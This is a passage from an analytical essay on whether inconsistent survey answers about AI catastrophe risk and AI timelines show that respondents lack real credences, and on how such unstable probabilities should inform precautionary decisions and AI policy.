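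On that version, the reason to say that someone has a credence of 25% in AI catastrophe is that it explains why she says "one in four" as readily as "25%", what she argues about with friends, and which news alarms her. A credence would explain much less about a respondent who put the risk from AI at 2% and then at 1 in 30 million, and who never otherwise thinks about the subject. Having a credence is therefore a matter of degree. Each mismatch between answers weakens the case for a credence without ruling one out, so the argument from mismatched answers supports less than its proponents conclude.

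People can also have information available for one purpose and not for another. Many people can type their PIN at a cash machine but can't recite it. If beliefs can be fragmented like this, a woman may have one credence about AI that guides her when she is thinking about films and headlines, and another when she is thinking about lightning and other causes of death. She would have had both before the survey began, so her mismatched answers would show that she has two credences rather than none.

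The fragmentation account could fit any set of answers if it allowed a separate credence for every form of question. To be testable, it has to predict that questions which bring the same facts to mind get the same answer. Estimates given as percentages alongside the list of rare events should then agree with estimates given as odds alongside the same list, and both should differ from estimates given without it.

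### Where the argument breaks

The second premise requires equivalent questions, and even the two timeline formats barely meet that requirement. A 50% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40 don't strictly contradict each other, because someone could coherently, if strangely, think that HLMI will come in the next 20 years or not for at least 40. The contradiction comes from giving both 50% and 30% for the same 20 years. To make sure the questions are equivalent, researchers should use each respondent's own date. If she says that HLMI is 50% likely by 2046, they can later ask her for its probability by 2046.

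The premise is also about individuals. The Expert Survey compares groups, but it allows a minimum estimate of how many individuals would answer differently depending on the format. In Adamczewski's figures for automating a retail salesperson's job, 85% of the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% point no later than 2043, which commits them to a chance of at least 50% by then. In the fixed-years group, a quarter gave 30% or less for 2043, so no more than 75% said 50% or more. Because the format was assigned at random, at least 10% of these researchers, sampling error aside, would have given answers on different sides of 50% depending on the format. The median answer in the fixed-years group was 50%, and if few respondents wrote exactly that, the minimum is closer to 35%.

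So some individuals would answer differently, though we can't tell which ones. But by the same reasoning, some people would rate −2 as larger than 2 if they saw each number alone, even though they don't believe it is larger. Different reports show different beliefs only if reports reveal beliefs. Adamczewski assumes that they do when he criticises fitted curves for departing from answers "where we know exactly what they believe". This is a fair criticism of curve-fitting, but as a claim about minds it assumes what defenders of the constructive view deny.

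The point about bets makes this step even harder to justify. At best, a report reveals the credence a person has once she has read the question. Two conflicting reports might reveal two credences, each formed in response to a different form of the question, and neither would show what she believed before she was asked. This is a problem for the argument, which requires that she had no earlier belief. It is equally a problem for anyone who takes matching answers as proof that she had one.

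The remaining step in the argument is from "no single number" to "no credence". *Belief Assessment* separates forming a belief from judging the probability that qualifies it, and a person can do the first without the second. She may think that AI is a more serious danger than asteroids and a less serious one than nuclear war, with reasons for both, before she has given any of them a percentage. If we define a credence as a number, she doesn't have one, but saying only that would be misleading because it doesn't distinguish her from somebody who has never heard of AI.

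Instability still supports a weaker conclusion than the original conclusion that a person has no credence. If she gives conflicting answers to questions that really are equivalent, and the answers differ by more than her ordinary noise, then they are not all accurate reports of one number that stays the same between questions.

### Would beliefs about disease survive?

Conflicting answers do not by themselves show that people have no credence, whether the subject is AI or something else. In Fischhoff and MacGregor's study of death rates, respondents' estimates conflicted across question formats, but they ranked diseases in much the same order in every format. If the conflict showed that they had no credences, it would also show that hardly anyone has a view about how dangerous diabetes is, and the consistent rankings suggest that people do have such views.

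A defender can reply that a death rate is a frequency, which one can be unsure about, rather than a credence. But if you know nothing about a particular patient except that she has diabetes, your credence that it will kill her should equal the death rate you expect. Without a stable estimate of the rate, you have no stable credence about the patient either.

A more promising reply is that the gap between the public's two answers about extinction is far larger than the gap for diabetes, at 13.3 units of log-odds against 4.7. Bias alone can still produce a large gap, but the size of the gap limits what that bias could be like. If switching to odds lowered every answer by 13.3 units, a person who wrote 50% on the percentage form would write 1 in 600,000 on the odds form. Nobody would do that for a coin toss, and the list of examples gave the odds of a coin toss anyway.

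The percentage scale may have a floor, with people using 1% or 2% for anything that seems very unlikely, so that it carries no information below that. A respondent who uses the scale this way might have a definite credence of 1 in a million, or nothing more definite than "very unlikely". It isn't believable that the scale instead squeezes all probabilities towards 50%, and small ones most. To turn 1 in 30 million into 2%, it would have to shrink log-odds to less than a quarter of their true size, and then someone who believed 5% would write 34%.

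The size of the gap therefore counts against particular explanations, but it doesn't show that there was no belief. It rules out the simplest biases, and it makes the indeterminate range too wide to be much use. It matters more whether people still rank risks in the same order when the format changes, as they did with diseases. The follow-up to the public survey would be more informative if it covered ten catastrophes instead of two. If the same person ranked engineered plagues above AI and AI above asteroids on both forms, she would have beliefs about AI risk even if both of her estimates of it were useless.

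The timeline effect, at about one unit, is much smaller than the effect for diabetes. If people have beliefs about diabetes despite the larger effect, the size of the timeline effect doesn't show that AI researchers have no beliefs about HLMI.

### Showing people their own conflict

The best way to make progress is to give both formats to the same people, show them where their answers conflict, and record what they do about it. The leading AI surveys don't give both formats to the same people. The old gambling studies went further, but the interviewer pressed people harder and harder until most of them gave in.

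Slovic notes that calling a gamble "overpriced" means only that its price was too high compared with the person's choice, not that the choice was her true preference and the price was the mistake. Similarly, the difference between the two dates for HLMI doesn't show which one is mistaken. The people who gave the dates are in the best position to say which one they would stand by.

Suppose several hundred AI researchers give the dates by which they think HLMI and other milestones are 50% likely, along with a range for each answer and how sure they are of it. Two weeks later, they give the probability of each milestone by their own 50% date, which is mixed in with other dates to hide the connection. Some get the same format both times instead, to show how much answers vary without a change of format. Everyone whose two answers conflict then sees them side by side in a short written message,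 with four options: keep the first, keep the second, write a new one, or leave both. Half see the first answer on the left and half see it on the right. A month later, they answer once more in a third format, such as comparing each milestone with a draw from a bag of balls.

Here is roughly what each account leads us to expect:

| Account | What people do about the conflict | A month later |
|---|---|---|
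| **True credence, distorted report** | Mostly keep the answer from one format, wherever it appears on the screen | Stay close to the answer they kept |
| **Constructed probability** | Often follow cues such as position or a round number | Follow the cues in the new question |
| **Indeterminate credence** | Often leave both, if both lie within their range | Land anywhere in that range |
| **Fragmented belief** | Write a new answer, with reasons from both occasions | Depends on which reasons come to mind |

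The study wouldn't need to be huge. If 200 people chose between their two answers, a 60–40 split in favour of one format would be about 2.8 standard errors from even. But people could favour a format only because it looks more authoritative. The ratings of sureness would help here. Lindley and colleagues quote the statistician Leonard Savage, who said that when our opinions conflict we give up the unsure ones for the sure ones, and complained that no theory he knew made that idea precise. If people abandon answers they had called firm as often as answers they had called guesses, their sense of being sure carries little information.

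The last column has another problem, because a person may also stay close to a number she constructed during the study. The experiment therefore needs two comparison questions. In one, participants are told at the start that, for instance, 12 of the 400 balls in a bag are red, so everyone has a definite credence about the chance of drawing a red one. In the other, they estimate the chance that a tin mine they have never heard of will close by 2035, and presumably nobody already has a credence about that. If answers about AI behave like answers about the bag, the researchers probably held credences, and if they behave like answers about the mine, the constructive view looks right. They would most likely fall in between, and closer to the bag for people who have thought about AI for years.

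Even this can't show what the person thought before the first question. For that, researchers would need something she wrote about AI before anyone surveyed her, such as an old blog post with a date in it, to compare with her first answer in each format.

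## What unstable credences mean for decisions that need probabilities

Governments and companies have to decide how careful to be with AI. Some of their decisions depend on how likely a catastrophe is, and people's estimates of that can change with how they are asked. Whether the change matters depends on the decision.

### When a framing effect changes the choice

Suppose a precaution completely removes the risk of a loss *L* and costs *L*/1,000. If the probability of the loss is *p*, the precaution saves *pL* on average, so it saves more than it costs whenever *p* is above 0.1%.

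AI researchers' median estimates of extinction risk were 5% with one wording and 10% with another. Both estimates favour the precaution, which is worth 50 times its cost at 5% and 100 times its cost at 10%. The public's two answers lead to opposite choices, because the precaution is worth 20 times its cost at 2% but only about a thirty-thousandth of its cost at 1 in 30 million.

This doesn't mean that small framing effects are harmless and large ones aren't. Here is whether three precautions pay at each of the four estimates:

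| Cost, as a share of the loss | 5% | 10% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One billionth** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **0.1%** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **7%** | No | Yes | No | No |

A framing effect changes a decision when the probability threshold for acting falls between the answers. When the precaution costs 7% of the loss, the researchers' twofold difference changes the decision, but the public's 600,000-fold difference doesn't. The format effect on timelines can also change a decision. If preparing for HLMI has value only if HLMI arrives within 20 years, and costs 40% of that value, preparing makes sense at the fixed-probabilities group's 50% but not at the fixed-years group's 30%.

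Few precautions remove a risk completely. One that costs 0.1% of the loss and removes a tenth of the risk is worth taking only if the risk is above 1%. The decision therefore also depends on the share of the risk removed, which someone has to elicit too.

A person who can't choose between 2% and 1 in 30 million might average them, but the raw average (1%) and the log-odds average (1 in 38,000) are on opposite sides of the 0.1% threshold. For this purpose the raw average is the right one, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability. It also gives the higher answer most of the influence. If she thinks there is more than a 5% chance that 2% is the right figure, she should take the precaution, since 5% of 2% is 0.1%. So merely doubting a high estimate is not enough reason to ignore it. (This assumes that she has a credence about which of her answers is right, which is a lot to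 ask of someone who may have none about extinction.)

### Choosing by the worst case

Someone with no usable probability could follow a rule that doesn't need one, such as *maximin*, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If extinction is possible without a precaution but not with it, maximin favours the precaution, whether its burden is a billionth as bad as extinction or 90% as bad.

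The rule can give terrible advice. Suppose one option pays either nothing or $1,000, and another pays either a tenth of a cent or $1. Maximin picks the second, to be sure of the tenth of a cent. The example is adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls, who is also the rule's best-known defender. Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice for their society without knowing what position they would have in it, and argued that they should choose as maximin recommends. But Mandle (2015) points out in *Maximin rule of choice* that Rawls did not think it a suitable guide to choices under uncertainty in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* gives his three conditions for using it:

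- The chooser has no basis for estimating probabilities, or only a very insecure one.
- She cares relatively little about doing better than the minimum that maximin secures.
- The other options could turn out in ways she could not accept.

Only the first condition is about probabilities, and Rawls later said that it plays a minor role. Even if framing effects showed that an AI catastrophe has no usable probabilities, they would establish only the least important of the three conditions. Extinction clearly meets the third condition, but the second is doubtful. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, argues that eliminating the worst cases for AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth.

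A person can give extra weight to bad outcomes even when she knows their probabilities exactly. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes this preference for avoiding risk from pessimism about unknown probabilities.

### Two ways to lack a probability

A probability can be unavailable because the evidence doesn't support one or because the chooser doesn't have one, and either can happen without the other. A patient who has never read about a well-studied drug may have no credence about its side effects, even though the trials support a precise figure. Conversely, in an example Sunstein takes from the social theorist Jon Elster, a political scientist states a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it. Sunstein adds that we could infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, but that the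 dogs still face uncertainty.

Rawls's condition is about the evidence, so the patient without a credence should look up the trials rather than act as if the worst side effect were certain.

Framing effects are direct evidence only about what the chooser has in mind. To conclude anything about the evidence itself, we need another premise, perhaps that if the evidence supported a probability, people would give roughly that probability in every format. Fischhoff and MacGregor's study shows that this premise is false. Official statistics supported a death rate for diabetes, but typical answers still differed about a hundredfold between formats.

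The premise is more plausible if it covers only people who know the evidence and have thought it through, but the framing studies didn't test such people. The closest examples are the sceptical and concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, who still disagreed by a factor of more than 150 after eight weeks. Their disagreement is better evidence that no particular probability is supported than any framing effect is.

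Some critics of p(doom) argue that probabilities of unprecedented catastrophes are not *canonical*, meaning stable across reasonable scientific frameworks given the available evidence. By contrast, suppose two astronomers put the chance that a newly discovered asteroid will hit the Earth at 10% and 0.1%, and then make observations that are a million times more likely if it is going to miss. By Bayes' rule, their estimates fall to about 1 in 9 million and 1 in a billion, so their initial disagreement no longer matters.

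A theory that predicts disaster from AI and a theory that predicts safety may both fit everything that has happened so far. If so, two people who start with estimates of 10% and 0.1% for the chance of disaster will stay there. New evidence could even widen the gap between their estimates. If a company halts a project because a model misbehaved, one may take this as a sign that AI is dangerous and the other as a sign that safeguards work.

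This differs from the claim that people construct their credences. It could be true of two perfectly consistent reasoners, each of whom gave the same answer in every format, and better elicitation would not make them agree. Its weak point is the assumption that present evidence fits both theories equally well. Evidence can bear on an event that has never happened, as the astronomers could work out what a much larger asteroid would do without having seen one land. The dispute is over how much experiments on current AI models reveal about later ones, and that is probably a matter of degree.

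### Rankings of outcomes may be constructed too

Maximin doesn't use probabilities, but it needs a ranking of outcomes, and the first evidence for construction came from rankings. The student in the gambling experiment preferred one bet when he chose between them and the other when he set prices. If an unstable credence counts as unavailable, an unstable preference should too, and maximin then lacks the ranking it needs.

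A defender can reply that the rule needs only a ranking of the worst cases, so it doesn't matter whether extinction is a thousand or a billion times as bad as the cost of the precaution. The student's two bets were worth almost the same on average, whereas hardly anyone would rank a higher tax bill as worse than extinction, however the question was asked.

That is a good reply when the worst cases are so far apart. But a government with the power to stop AI development might use it to make itself permanent. Some people think permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction, and others think it would be better. Many have probably never compared the two, so their ranking could easily depend on how they are asked.

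Maximin also gives no guidance when the precaution only reduces the risk of extinction, because the worst outcome is then the same with or without it. One way out is to count only realistic outcomes, as the philosopher Stephen Gardiner does in a version of the rule that Sunstein discusses. But whether extinction is realistic depends on roughly how likely it is. A risk of 2% probably counts and a risk of 1 in 30 million probably doesn't, so the decision again depends on how the question was framed.

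Ranking outcomes from best to worst doesn't tell us when to use maximin. In one of Sunstein's examples, the first option's best and worst outcomes are 10 and −5, and the second's are 15 and −6. Maximin picks the first because its worst outcome is less bad. That is sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but foolish if it is trivial. The chooser therefore needs at least a rough idea of how much worse one outcome is than another.

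Formal results give another reason for caution. Some precise versions of the precautionary principle conflict with other criteria for good decisions. Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* shows that these conflicts also arise when probabilities are missing or people can't compare the outcomes.

### Should policy use the numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: similar past events, a reliable theory, or the forecaster's track record. For asteroids, scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to estimate the damage from a large one. Narayanan and Kapoor think that no past events are similar enough to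 extinction from AI, and that no theory could supply a probability for it.

They also think track records can't show whether someone overestimates rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. By their calculation, telling the two apart would take on the order of a hundred million questions with one common scoring rule and a trillion with the Brier score.

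Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would have true probabilities below 1%, so a test made up entirely of rare events could use about 1,000 questions. A simpler check is to have someone estimate the chances of unrelated rare events and see whether any happen. If they give 300 events a 1% chance each and are right, there is only about a 5% chance that none happens. Researchers could therefore find out whether people inflate small risks when they answer in percentages. They could not confirm an answer of 1 in 30 million this way, because that would take about 90 million events.

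The lack of similar events is a more serious problem, since a forecaster who is good at judging the risks from lightning and falling fridges may be very bad at judging those from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that a guess is not enough. Framing effects strengthen this argument. A minister who cited the public's 2% estimate to defend an expensive law would have to explain why she ignored the same people's answer of 1 in 30 million on a different form.

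Karger answers, in his interview with 80,000 Hours, that decisions already rest on forecasts. Participants in congressional hearings on AI assume that the risk is big enough to matter, but rarely say how big they think it is. Once they state a number, others can say whether theirs is higher or lower and why. Economists have surveyed forecasts of inflation and growth since the 1960s for similar reasons. Karger accepts that researchers don't yet know how to elicit small probabilities, and suggests that anyone using the numbers in a model add uncertainty to allow for this.

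The threshold example supports Karger. A government that turns down the 0.1% precaution because the risk seems too small is treating that risk as less than 0.1%, even if nobody says so. But the example doesn't show that a survey's number is better than the unstated one it replaces.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. If a policy's other benefits are enough to justify it, it is worth adopting at any probability, and no framing effect can change that. Choosing only such policies is harder to justify, because it would rule out the 0.1% precaution, which has no other benefits, and so would treat the risk as zero. One reader of their essay replied that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves forecast that restrictions on AI development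 would increase existential risk.

Both sides want forecasters to explain their estimates. Karger says US intelligence agencies made little use of accurate crowd forecasts partly because decision-makers wanted the reasoning as well as a number. He also suspects that people whose estimates differ tenfold might agree on a policy such as legal liability for AI systems. We would expect them to agree whenever both estimates are above the probability at which the policy becomes worthwhile.

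### Building a credence well

If people can construct probabilities well or badly, as Shafer and Tversky thought, then a probability isn't flawed just because someone constructed it. Payne and colleagues proposed a "building code" for preferences, and a similar code for credences might work as follows.

An interviewer first defines what counts as a catastrophe, the date by which it must occur, and what governments are assumed to do about AI in the meantime. The respondent gives her estimate as a percentage one day and as odds on another, with a list of comparison risks ranging from common to very rare. She writes down her reasons for and against, and estimates the main steps separately. Where her answers conflict, she says which she would keep and why. If she can't decide, she reports a range. The result may still be wrong, but other people can see how she reached it and challenge a particular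 step.

The reasons for and against could have numbers of their own. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, applies Shafer's theory of belief functions to AI. An expert rates the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, *C*, and of the evidence against it, *N*. Whatever is left over is ignorance, so the three add up to 1. The corresponding probability is

*p* = *C* / (*C* + *N*).

Lohn uses this to show how the 250-fold gap between the concerned and sceptical groups could arise even if both saw equally strong evidence for a catastrophe. The numbers are hypothetical:

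| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Concerned** | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |
| **Sceptical** | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |

The formula may also explain why some people's estimates are so easy to move. If both groups learn something that turns 0.01 of their ignorance into evidence against a catastrophe, the sceptics' probability hardly changes, while the concerned group's falls from 25% to about 4%. Lohn's extra questions might reveal how easily an estimate would move, which a single probability doesn't. Lohn accepts that experts will find these strengths as hard to judge as probabilities, and the answers may well depend on the format too.

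A respondent may not need to give a number when the decision is clear without one. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk of catastrophe exceeds 0.1%, she only has to say whether a catastrophe is more or less likely than drawing the one marked ball from a bag of 1,000. If she says "more likely" each time the interviewer rewords the question, the choice is settled, even if her estimate varies between 1% and 20%.

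### What survives a change of question

Policymakers could go further and rely only on rankings and rough bounds that stay the same however researchers word the question. Regulators already do something similar, which Sunstein calls *breakeven analysis*. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, they can adopt it without knowing how likely each value in that range is.

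A few results in the AI data hold across question formats. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher in either format gave HLMI at least a 10% chance within 10 years and at least a 50% chance within 40. That is enough to justify any preparation that would be worthwhile at lower probabilities. But these bounds don't hold when the wording changes from HLMI to FAOL, for which the medians were far lower.

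Rankings are less helpful. The public put extinction from AI below extinction from all causes on both forms, but logic requires that order. Researchers put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) before full automation of labor (FAOL) in both formats, which is hard to reconcile with the definitions, so an answer that stays the same across framings can still be mistaken.

The researchers' median estimates for extinction stayed between 5% and 10% across three wordings, far above the 0.1% threshold, but all three wordings asked for percentages. Lowering 5% to 0.1% would take a shift of about four units of log-odds. This is four times the format effect on HLMI dates, but less than a third of the drop in the public's estimates when respondents saw odds and examples. A survey could test whether the researchers' median stays above the threshold by asking some of them whether the risk is above or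 below 1 in 1,000.
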